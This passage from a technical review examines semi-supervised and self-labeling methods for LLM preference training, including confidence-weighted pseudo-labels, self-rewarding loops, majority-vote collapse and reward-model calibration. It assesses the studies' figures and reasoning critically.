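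The starting model is one possible explanation. Before preference training, each policy went through supervised fine-tuning on the responses that its own labels marked as better. If Afzali and colleagues compared each policy with its own fine-tuned starting model, worse labels would also have weakened the baseline. They partly address this by comparing two trained Qwen policies directly. On all four datasets, the gold reward was higher for the CW-PO policy's response than for that of the policy trained on human labels more than half the time.

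The size of the advantage is also uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data, Afzali and colleagues report a win rate of 61.8% with human labels in one comparison and 71.1% in another. Using the top 30% of pseudo-labels gives 71.3%, which is well above the first figure but about equal to the second. For OPT-1.3B, the two figures with human labels are 64.4% and 71.5%, and CW-PO's 69.9% lies between them. The paper's best-known claim, that CW-PO with 20% of the human labels outperforms DPO with all of them, is based on 70.3% against 69.7%. The reported standard deviations, mostly between one and five points, measure variation between parts of the test set, not between training runs.

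### When the labeler has learned the wrong thing

Afzali and colleagues also tested systematic errors, which matter more for a confidence filter than random errors do. While training for helpfulness, they added harmful examples to the labeler's training data, choosing cases with a large difference in reward and marking the harmful response as better. As the poisoned share rose from 5% to 20%, the Qwen policy's win rate on harmlessness prompts fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with CW-PO and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method.

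CW-PO lost about half as much, but the harmful preference still reached the policy. At the lowest level of poisoning, CW-PO did slightly worse than the other method. The two methods train their labelers differently, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

Unfamiliar responses caused a larger failure. In online training, the policy writes new responses as it learns, and the labeler judges them immediately. On the combined dialogue data, a Qwen2.5-3B policy reached a win rate of 85.3% with a dedicated reward model, but 55.1% with the small labeler and confidence weights. Without the weights, Tao and Li's method reached 56.3%. The labeler had learned from a fixed set of responses, and Afzali and colleagues show that the policy's new responses are quite different from these in a language model's internal representation. If low confidence reliably signaled unfamiliar pairs, the weights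 should have prevented much of this drop.

### Labeling one response at a time

A preference pair requires two responses to the same prompt, but most fine-tuning data contains only one. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) labels such single responses as winning or losing. Its method, SSPO, uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward r. It estimates how the rewards of winning and losing responses are distributed in the labeled pairs and sets the cutoff δ where the fewest responses would fall on the wrong side. SSPO labels an unpaired response a winner if its reward is above δ and a loser otherwise. For a winner, the loss is −log σ(r − δ), as if the response had been paired with a losing response whose reward was δ.

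This cutoff assigns labels but discards nothing. The loss is also steepest near the cutoff, where SSPO's labels are least certain, so the least certain responses have the most influence, the opposite of CW-PO. A schedule protects the policy by starting training on the labeled pairs alone, then lowering their weight toward their share of the data. With 611 labeled pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses, that weight can fall to 3%.

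Lee and colleagues support the cutoff with a theorem. It assumes that the rewards are independent draws, that winners have a higher mean (μ_w) than losers (μ_l), and that neither distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve with spread σ_w or σ_l. For n labeled pairs, let t₁ and t₂ satisfy

n · (exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)) ≤ α

If some cutoff δ equals both μ_l + t₁ and μ_w − t₂, then with probability at least 1 − α, every losing reward in the labeled set is at or below δ and every winning reward is at or above it.

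The double equation for δ is the demanding part, because it requires the means to be t₁ + t₂ apart. With 611 pairs, spreads of 1 and an α of 0.05, they must be nine spreads apart. Real reward models fall far short of this. If rewards follow bell curves and the two rewards in a pair are independent, a model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has means only about 0.74 spreads apart, and the best single cutoff would mislabel about 36% of responses. Lee and colleagues accept that the theorem is a conceptual foundation for models that already separate good responses from bad ones. The theorem does not bound the error on the unpaired responses that SSPO labels.

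In their experiments, the labeled pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determine the winner. UltraFeedback is also one of the eight datasets in SSRM, so the original labels there were not all human either. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests models on general instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The win rates are corrected for length.

| Training method | 611 labeled pairs | 6,113 labeled pairs |
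|---|---|---|
| DPO on the labeled pairs | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on the unpaired responses | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

Training a model to imitate every unpaired response as though it were good, without pseudo-labels, achieves almost all of SSPO's gain over DPO. The pseudo-labels add at most half a point to the length-corrected win rate and 1.1 to 1.2 points to the uncorrected one. The unpaired responses were already of high quality, so there may have been few bad ones to find.

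The table also contains a rare independent test of SSRM, which did worse than plain DPO here. With Llama3-8B and 611 pairs, SSRM scored higher than DPO (14.9% versus 12.1%), but it scored lower on MT-Bench with both models. Lee and colleagues started SSRM with far fewer labels than He and colleagues had used, and He and colleagues warn that a poorly trained first model can pass its errors on to later rounds.

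### Calibrating on human labels only

Another weakness of using a single cutoff for all prompts is that training on pairs determines only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the better and worse responses scores of 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, but a cutoff of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt as winners and both responses to the second as losers.

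Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, address this while training reward models for individual users, each of whom has labeled only a few dozen pairs or so. They add a penalty on the average of the two scores in each labeled pair:

penalty = ((r_chosen + r_rejected) / 2)²

In the example, this pulls both pairs of scores toward 0.5 and −0.5, and a cutoff at zero then labels all four responses correctly. Xu and colleagues also prove that the expected loss from comparing a chosen response on one prompt with a rejected response on another exceeds the ordinary pairwise loss by at most a quarter of the variance of these averages.

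PerSPL then converts scores into confidence with a calibrator fitted separately for each user. The calibrator marks each chosen response in the user's labeled pairs as 1 and each rejected one as 0, and fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. A confidence of 0.8 means about 80% of the labeled responses with similar scores were chosen. PerSPL keeps an unpaired response as a winner if its confidence is above the threshold τ, keeps it as a loser if its confidence is below 1 − τ, and otherwise leaves it out. It then trains a freshly initialized scoring layer on the labeled pairs and the retained responses, and repeats the process.

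The calibrator is never fitted to pseudo-labels, so the model's agreement with its own labels cannot directly raise its confidence. Inflated scores don't affect the calibrator either, because its curve, like a top-N% rule, depends only on the order of the scores. This protection is incomplete because the same labeled pairs train the model and fit the calibrator. If the model has memorized those pairs, it will separate them too well, and the calibrator will overstate the model's accuracy on new responses. With 50 pairs per user, the curve is also fitted to only 100 scores.

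Xu and colleagues tested each part separately on HelpSteer2, where they simulated users from human ratings, and on summaries of Reddit posts, where the users were real. The table gives average accuracy over five runs for users who took part in the main training. The two HelpSteer2 columns differ in how much the simulated users' preferences diverge.

| Training | HelpSteer2, milder differences | HelpSteer2, sharper differences | Reddit, 100 labels per user | Reddit, 150 labels per user |
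|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled pairs only | 70.9% | 65.4% | 69.5% | 69.0% |
| With the penalty | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| With pseudo-labels | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| With both | 71.6% | 66.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Without the penalty, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 3 to 6.5 points, even though they had passed a confidence filter. Adding the penalty turned this loss into a gain of 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new users, introduced only after the main training, the gain was between 0 and 0.6 points, and in three of the four settings it was too small to distinguish from no effect. Across all four benchmarks, the full method still had a higher average accuracy than seven other personalized or general reward models.

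Accuracy on HelpSteer2 with sharper differences varied by only 0.30 points across thresholds τ from 0.5 to 0.9. Setting τ to 0.5, which practically switches the filter off, lowered accuracy by 0.19 points compared with the 0.6 that Xu and colleagues used. Labeled pairs always kept 70% of the weight in that test, which may have limited the harm from wrong pseudo-labels.

Pseudo-labels were less useful on responses from unfamiliar models here too. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels and varied which language models had written the unpaired responses. Pseudo-labels added 3.21 points when these were the same models that had written the labeled responses, but only 0.66 points when they were two other models. The smaller gain was still positive, unlike the result in the online test of CW-PO.

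### Comparisons that are still missing

All four methods improved on the few available labels in most of their developers' tests. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from filtering or weighting by confidence, because the gains tend to be smallest in the strictest comparisons. SSRM gained 10 to 15 points over a model trained on much less data. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SSPO gained at most 1.2 points over DPO plus fine-tuning on the same extra responses. PerSPL's largest average gain over the same model without pseudo-labels was 3.2 points. The tests measure different things, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

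| Comparison | SSRM | CW-PO | SSPO | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels without a filter or weights | no | yes | has no filter | yes, on one dataset |
| Extra responses without pseudo-labels | no | no | yes | no |
| A random selection of the same size | no | no | has no filter | no |
| Original labels on the retained pairs | no | no | uses single responses | uses single responses |
| Repeated training runs | no | no | no | yes |

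Training on a random selection of the same size would show whether a smaller dataset helps by itself. It plausibly could for CW-PO, because the policies trained for five epochs and may have overfitted the full set. If training on a random 30% of the pairs gave worse results than training on all of them, the case for selecting pairs by confidence would be stronger.

Training on the original labels of the retained pairs would separate the effect of selecting pairs from the effect of relabeling them. If human labels on the most confident 30% worked as well as the labeler's, a developer who already had those human labels would need the labeler only to choose pairs. If the human labels worked worse, the labeler would be correcting human mistakes. Both He et al. and Afzali et al. had the original labels for every pair, so either team could have run this test without collecting new data.

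The same labels could have shown the retained set's accuracy within groups of pairs, such as those in which the labeler picked the longer response. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter may favor easy responses and recommend checking accuracy and coverage by group before using a filter. None of the four studies reports such a check, so a filter in any of them could have raised average accuracy without removing the labeler's confident bias toward longer responses.

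## Repeated rounds in which a model labels its own responses

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling relabeled the same pairs in every round, so only the labeler changed. When one model both writes the responses and judges them, each round changes the responses too. The best-known method of this kind comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a model fine-tuned on example conversations and repeats three steps:

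1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The same model, prompted as a judge, scores them. A higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response then form a preference pair.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model begins the next round.

The method relies on each round improving the model's judging as well as its writing. But errors in its judging also affect what it writes. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, so a model that wrongly prefers long responses learns to write them, and the next round's pairs contain longer responses.

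In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on Mistral-7B-Instruct. GPT-4 compared the model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Rounds | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
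| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

By the uncorrected win rate, every round helped. The corrected rate peaked after the first round and then lost most of its gain.

### Agreement between successive versions

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's verdicts with those of its previous version. The two versions should agree when one response is clearly better, but when the responses are equally good, small chance differences in training may lead to different verdicts.

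In each round, the model writes five responses to every prompt and ranks them by its implicit reward, here the change in each response's log-probability since the initial model. The previous version ranks the same five. The consistency rate C is the share of response pairs that both versions order alike, averaged over all prompts. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs for a prompt, that prompt contributes 0.8. The model then trains on the best and worst response to each prompt:

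loss = C · (DPO loss with the best as winner) + (1 − C) · (DPO loss with the worst as winner)

This is the label-smoothed loss, cDPO, with an assumed flip rate of 1 − C. When C is 0.92, the loss stops widening the reward margin at ln(0.92 / 0.08), or about 2.44.

The table shows Llama-3's average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and arithmetic. Plain self-rewarding here also uses the implicit reward. Prompting the model to judge its own responses worked worse, lowering accuracy to 77.62% after one round.

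| Rounds of self-labeling | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

CREAM prevented the steep decline, but it is less clear whether agreement identified the correct labels. Wang, He and colleagues also tried giving each prompt its own consistency rate, which should work better if agreement indicates which labels to trust. After two rounds, this version reached 82.24%, about a point lower than the version with one average rate for the whole dataset. They attribute the difference to noise in estimating a rate from five responses.

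The paper also gives two different consistency rates for the first round, 0.39 in one place and 0.73 in another. When the rate is below 0.5, the loss puts more weight on the reversed labels than on the original ones. If 0.39 is the rate used in training, the model trained against its own rankings and still improved by 1.5 points. A rate below 0.5 is plausible in this round because the initial model has no implicit reward, so its log-probabilities serve as the earlier ranking. The newer model's reward subtracts those same log-probabilities, which tends to make the two rankings disagree.

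CREAM raised the accuracy of the weaker Llama-2 from 49.35% to 50.51% in two rounds. Labels from an external reward model, helped by the true answers to the training questions, raised it to 59.35%. Stability kept Llama-2 from deteriorating but added little of the information it lacked.

Wang, He and colleagues also prove that alternating between labeling and training converges. The labeling step picks the label with the lower loss, and the training step then reduces that loss, so the loss never rises. The proof treats the pairs as fixed, although in practice each round produces new ones. The loss measures only how well the model fits its own labels, so a model can converge while its labels remain wrong.

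### Why high agreement can be weak evidence

By the second round, successive versions of CREAM agreed on 92% of pairs, while the model's ranking accuracy was at most about 70% on both RewardBench and a set of its own responses with known answers. A little algebra shows how much such agreement is worth. Suppose two labelers each have accuracy a and agree on a share g of pairs. On the pairs where they agree,

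accuracy = (g + 2a − 1) / (2g)

If two labelers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of the agreed labels are correct. If they instead agree on 92% of pairs, only 72% of the agreed labels are correct, so keeping just those pairs improves accuracy by two percentage points over using one labeler for every pair. For a given accuracy, labelers who agree more often share more of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct.

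Successive versions of a model share almost all their weights, and the later one has trained on labels from the earlier one. We should therefore expect high agreement between them whether those labels were right or wrong.

### Two judges inside one model

A model trained with DPO can judge a pair of responses in two ways, by its implicit reward or by giving a verdict when prompted. The two methods work differently, so they might make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that during plain self-rewarding, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round with Mistral-7B. If their errors were independent, agreement of exactly 50% would mean that at least one method was no more accurate than chance. Consistent with this, the prompted verdicts were right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs for which the model gave one.

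In their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), whenever one of the two judges has a confidence above 0.7, a consistency loss trains the other toward the confident judge's probability and toward greater certainty. DPO then trains only on the pairs where both judges pick the same response. The model relabels pairs at every training step, so the labels always come from its latest version. To reduce known biases, the prompted judge averages over four prompts, which include both orders of the responses, and later rounds add a length penalty to counteract the preference for long answers.

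The figures below are length-corrected win rates for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Source of labels | Start | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 24.9% |

SCIR even beat an external reward model, which suggests that the combination of techniques is effective. Agreement between judges explains only part of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round, which began at 18.5%, with one component removed each time. The model reached 22.7% without the consistency loss and 22.4% without the relabeling and agreement filter, so each version kept more than 60% of that round's gain.

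On RewardBench, labels on which both judges agreed were more accurate than either judge's labels alone. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of these agreed labels rose over the rounds under SCIR and fell under plain self-rewarding. This is better evidence for relying on agreement than CREAM provides, because accuracy was measured against outside labels. But the consistency loss also trains the judges to match each other, so their agreement should become less informative as training continues, and a confident bias in one judge can spread to the other.

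### Votes that carry over from earlier rounds

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies agreement over time only to the judge, a model trained to write a critique of two responses and then a verdict. The response pairs stay fixed, so this tests only the judging half of the self-rewarding loop.

Each time a pair comes up in training, the model judges it eight times. Count a verdict for response A as +1 and one for response B as −1. The new label is then

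label = sign(average of the eight verdicts + average of the pair's earlier labels)

Suppose the current verdicts favor B by five to three, an average of −0.25, while the earlier labels were A, A and B, an average of +0.33. The sum is +0.08, so the label is A. If the two averages cancel, the pair gives no training signal. The model receives a reward of +1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that does not. A matching verdict gets another 0.1 if its critique is among the most similar to the others.

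The table gives the average score of Qwen3-8B on five tests of reward models.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5% |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 73.5% |
| ConsistRM without earlier labels | 70.4% |
| ConsistRM without current verdicts | 72.3% |

Removing the earlier labels left the model slightly worse than before training, so keeping them stabilized the process. The accuracy of the labels on the training pairs, measured against human labels, rose from 80.25% to 91.5%, which is direct evidence that self-labeling can correct errors when the model starts out mostly right.

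Liang and colleagues did use human labels, however, to remove the pairs that the model judged correctly all eight times. They also retrained the model after deleting the pairs whose pseudo-labels contradicted the human ones, and the average score changed only from 73.5% to 73.3%. The remaining errors, about 9.5% of labels late in training, apparently did little harm.

ConsistRM also made verdicts less dependent on the order of the responses. When a verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on two of the tests rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels. Swapping the order is a more demanding check than repeating the question, because the better response stays the same, so a verdict that changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. The check does not catch a judge that always picks the longer response, since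 its verdict is the same in both orders.

### Disagreement under dropout

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, look for unreliable preference pairs by perturbing the model that labels them. Their method, UPO, first trains a policy, a reward model and an estimator on labeled preference data. The estimator is a copy of the policy with an added output layer that predicts whether the labeled winner of a pair is really better.

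In every round, the policy writes new responses, the reward model ranks them, and the estimator judges each resulting pair ten times with different units switched off. If p is the probability from one run and H is entropy, the pair's uncertainty is

u = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Pairs with a low u are more likely to enter training. The value of u measures how much the runs differ, not their confidence or whether they support the label.

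| Ten estimates that the label is right | u |
|---|---|
| All 0.99 | 0 |
| All 0.5 | 0 |
| All 0.01 | 0 |
| Five at 0.95 and five at 0.05 | 0.49 |

A near tie therefore counts as fully reliable, as does a pair whose label the estimator consistently rejects. So u measures epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Like the dropout filter that Rizve and colleagues used on images, it also cannot detect any bias that all ten runs share.

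The method also smooths each label according to its uncertainty. The printed formula always gives the reversed label at least half the weight, so the experiments presumably used a different formula.

After three rounds, UPO raised Zephyr-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 to 13.04%, compared with 9.12% for DPO on the original labels. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty measure, since UPO also trained on many more pairs. UPO's win rate against the model from before preference training was 69.9% after one round, 71.5% after two and 70.2% after three. The small decline in the last round could be chance, but it resembles the declines that followed the peaks in the other loops.

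### Majority votes on questions with known answers

Researchers can test agreement more cleanly in mathematics, because they can hide the correct answers during training and check the model's answers against them afterward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that uses DPO to train the model on preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred response reaches the majority answer and the other reaches a different one.

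A majority-vote label can be wrong because the sampled answers happen to miss the model's usual answer, or because the usual answer is itself wrong. More votes reduce only the first kind of error. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 12% of the time with 33 votes and about 1% with 129. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 88% of the time with 33 votes and about 99% with 129.

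Wang, Wang and colleagues show how such errors can reinforce themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was only 0.8%. Almost all its pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, yet the share of votes for the most common answer rose toward 100% while accuracy fell to zero. This was a single run, and accuracy could fall by only 0.8 percentage points. The rise in agreement matters more, because a developer without the answers would have seen only that.

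Collapse also occurred elsewhere. They trained five models on six sets of questions with each of four methods.

| Training signal | Collapsed runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Low entropy (RENT) | 11 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 3 |
| Majority vote, also across reworded questions (Co-Reward) | 3 |
| Their own vote-weighted method | 2 |

Replacing raw confidence with agreement thus made training much more stable. But some runs not marked as collapsed also lost accuracy. On a set of 1,351 mathematics questions, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the vote-weighted method raised it to 45.3%.

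That method makes smaller updates when the majority is narrow, which guards against sampling error. A decisive wrong majority still produces a full update, and Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Once all the answers to a question agree, there is no losing response to form a pair, so the model stops learning from that question whether the answer is right or wrong.

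### When collapse comes

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compare methods that draw their rewards from the model itself, including its confidence and majority votes. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method. They conclude that these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences, and that when performance collapses depends mainly on whether the model's initial confidence is higher for correct answers, not on engineering choices.

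The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty shows how much each round sharpens the model's answers. If the majority answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, one round of ideal training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). With β at 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The model answers 60 of them correctly 60% of the time and the other 40 correctly 40% of the time, so its accuracy starts at 52%. Sharpening every question separately raises accuracy toward 60%, the share of questions on which the initial majority was right. Wang, Wang and colleagues found something close to this on the MATH500 test, where Llama-3.2-3B came to solve about 90% of the problems that its initial majority vote had solved, along with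 some new ones.

Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately would make accuracy rise and then level off. The later fall must therefore come from questions influencing one another through shared weights. For example, a model that gave the same answer to every question would have perfect agreement but almost no accuracy.

He, Zuo and colleagues find that training on small datasets can avoid collapse, even when all the initial majorities are wrong. They also find that the number of steps before a model collapses predicts how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers, so a short run without labels can help a developer choose a model.

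Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reach a related conclusion by measuring how long the training reward keeps rising. In training on just eight problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's reward rose for 302 steps, during which its accuracy on MATH500 increased by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B's reward leveled off after 55 steps, with an accuracy gain of 10.8 points. Qwen models also improved on mathematics and science when the rewards came from the model itself, while Llama models did not.

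When Rahman and colleagues corrupted the labels, Llama's training reward on mathematics followed almost the same curve at every error rate up to 90%, although its test accuracy fell once half the labels were wrong. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. A better predictor of learning from weak labels was whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer before training. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning beforehand allowed it to learn from such labels.

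### Buying true labels and learning from wrong ones

A few true answers can change the direction of training. In the example of 100 questions, the vote share is 60% whether the majority is right or wrong, so it can't be used to choose which answers to buy. A true answer reverses the update if it is for one of the 40 questions where the majority is wrong, but only confirms what the model was already learning if it is for one of the other 60. *When Self-Belief Misleads* therefore advises buying labels where the true answer would change the training signal most, though that change is hard to estimate before seeing the answer.

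*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that training on wrong majority votes can still produce useful updates if the errors do not share a direction. Suppose 100 wrong labels each push some feature of the model, such as its preference for long answers, one unit up or down. If the directions are random, the typical net push is about 10 units. If 80 labels push one way and 20 push the other, it is 60. With 10,000 labels and the same 80/20 split, the figures are about 100 and 6,000. Random pushes largely cancel, so the remaining update reinforces whatever useful habits the responses share, such as working through a problem in steps.

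### What carries over to preference pairs

Sharpening also applies to preference pairs, because it requires only that a model be rewarded for its own usual verdict. More votes will make a biased judge's labels more stable but not more accurate. The favorable result for wrong votes applies less well to preference pairs, because it requires errors that don't share a direction, and labeling errors caused by length share one by definition.

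Agreement is also weaker evidence for a preference than for a numerical answer. If a model solves a math problem 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the correct answer still wins the vote. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so if the model judges the pair correctly 40% of the time, the other 60% of its verdicts all go to the worse response, which wins the vote.

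Near ties have no correct winner, so unanimity is the wrong goal for them. He, Zuo and colleagues exclude general self-rewarding methods from their analysis, so their findings about when collapse occurs may not hold for preferences.

Collapse is also harder to detect without an answer key. Developers usually substitute a win rate judged by another model, but in the Mistral-7B-Instruct runs the raw win rate kept rising while the length-corrected win rate fell. Human labels from the first round cover responses that the model no longer writes, so a developer needs new ones for a random sample of each round's pairs.

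## How well reward-model confidence matches accuracy

A model cannot measure how often it is wrong by checking its verdicts only against its own other verdicts. Measuring that requires outside labels, which several teams have used to compare reward models' confidence with their accuracy. They reported calibration errors ranging from under 3% to almost 27%, though they tested different models and measured different things.

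### Reward models with a range around each score

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. The first trains 20 small scoring layers on top of the same language model, and the second trains eight sets of lightweight changes to the model's weights. The third computes a DPO policy's implicit reward 20 times with different units switched off each time. The fourth trains a single scoring layer and estimates how much its weights could vary while still fitting the training data.

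The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback. They ruled out settings with an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.05 on held-out pairs, then tested the best remaining ones on RewardBench, where the ECE stayed below 0.1 for Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Because the search had already removed badly calibrated settings, an untuned reward model may not be as well calibrated.

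No method was always best, and the starting model often mattered more than the method. Methods that train only a scoring layer did much better when they started from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs.

*RewardUQ* counts a verdict as confident only if the ranges around the two scores do not overlap. The South African pair, with scores of 3.5 and 1.5, passes if each score could be off by 0.1 but fails if each could be off by 1, because the ranges then meet at 2.5. This test should reject some unfamiliar pairs that a margin threshold would keep, but *RewardUQ* does not compare the two as filters.

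The researchers rank the methods by a score that rewards confident correct verdicts and subtracts a penalty for confident errors:

penalty = confident errors / (all errors + 0.2 · correct verdicts)

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which they attribute to overconfidence in larger models. In a hypothetical example, a small model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 pairs and confident on 30 of those, while a larger model is wrong on 100 and confident on 25. The larger model makes fewer confident errors, but its penalty is higher (0.089 against 0.083) because 25% of its errors are confident, compared with 15% for the small model. A confidence filter would pass fewer wrong labels from the larger model but would also stop a smaller share of its errors.

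Small models had a calibration problem too. Their probabilities clustered near 0.5, and when they were more certain than that, they were slightly overconfident.

### Fitting the margins to human labels

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with one constant, T, and Platt scaling uses two, a and b. With the margin taken in favor of the response the labeler picked, the formulas are:

temperature scaling: confidence = σ(margin / T)

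Platt scaling: confidence = σ(a · margin + b)

The developer chooses the constants by collecting human labels for some pairs and minimizing the average loss on them. The loss is −log(confidence) when the labeler is right and −log(1 − confidence) when it is wrong, so confident mistakes have the highest loss.

Suppose a labeler is right on 75% of pairs with a margin of 2 and on 85% of pairs with a margin of 4. Its raw confidence is 0.88 for the first group and 0.98 for the second. A temperature of 1.82 lowers the first to 0.75 but the second only to 0.90. Platt scaling, with a = 0.32 and b = 0.46, matches both groups. It also gives a confidence of 0.61 at a margin of zero, where the labeler has no reason to favor either response, so the fitted curve is only trustworthy within the range of margins the human labels cover.

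In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the lowest calibration error after Platt scaling. They trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on real conversations instead of preference pairs. Another language model sorted each user's next message by level of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit approval, and the reward models learned to predict that level on a scale from 1 to 4.

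They tested calibration on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. After fitting the constants a and b on half of the pairs, they measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Because both halves come from the same benchmark, the test shows that two constants can correct the margins on pairs like those used for fitting, but not that the same constants would work on other data.

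The reward models' margins also separated right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. A margin cutoff of 0.2 kept about half of the verdicts, and 87% of those were correct. Accuracy on the full set was 77.0% for the smaller model and 78.4% for the larger one, so the discarded half must have been right about 67% to 70% of the time. Discarding those verdicts removed roughly 70% of the errors, whereas discarding a random half would have removed about 50%.

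A reward model that is well calibrated elsewhere may be poorly calibrated on the hardest level of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model resists superficial cues. Peng and colleagues report accuracy there but not calibration. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another reward model, was right on 71.9% of the middle level and 42.1% of the hardest. Confidence in the picked response is never below 0.5, so this model's average confidence on the hardest pairs must exceed its accuracy by at least 7.9 points, whatever temperature is used. The 8-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues trained was much more accurate on the hardest pairs, at 69.7%.

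### Probabilities that answer different questions

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.18% on RewardBench, against 26.72% for a baseline, but these figures are for single responses. The reward model rates each response from 1 to 9, and its next-token probabilities for the nine digits form a distribution over ratings. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's.

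The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-32B on preference pairs. In a second version, they added labels marking responses as bad, normal or good, and trained the model to put its ratings in the matching third of the nine-point scale. They measured calibration by grouping the ratings into the same three tiers and comparing them with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

| Model | Accuracy in the calibration test | ECE | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
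|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B without this training | 69.56% | 26.72% | not given |
| Trained on pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% | 91.3% |
| Trained on pairs and tiers | 90.90% | 5.18% | 88.9% |

The last model had an advantage on this test because it was trained on the same kind of tier labels. Its better calibration on tiers did not mean better preference labels, since it was slightly worse than the model above it at picking the better response in a pair.

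If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was roughly 96% for the untrained model, 92% for the middle one and 96% for the last. The last model would then have been about as confident as the first, with a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy because its accuracy had risen.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined how well reward models estimate the chance that each of four responses is the best. They used the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and excluded the category that contains ties. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in such tasks can make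 the whole answer wrong, so confidence that tracks gradual differences in quality predicts correctness less well.

They compute the ECE over all four probabilities, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it does for pairs. Suppose a model gives its favorite a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, but the favorite is best only 60% of the time. The favorite's probability is then 0.1 too high. If the other three are equally likely to be best, each of their probabilities is about 0.033 too low, so the average gap over all four is 0.05.

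A model can be calibrated on which of several responses is best and still be miscalibrated on pairs. In one constructed example, all six orders of items A, B and C are equally likely, but a model splits its probability evenly among only three of those orders. It correctly gives each item a one-third chance of ranking first, but it gives A a two-thirds chance of ranking above B, when the true chance is one half.

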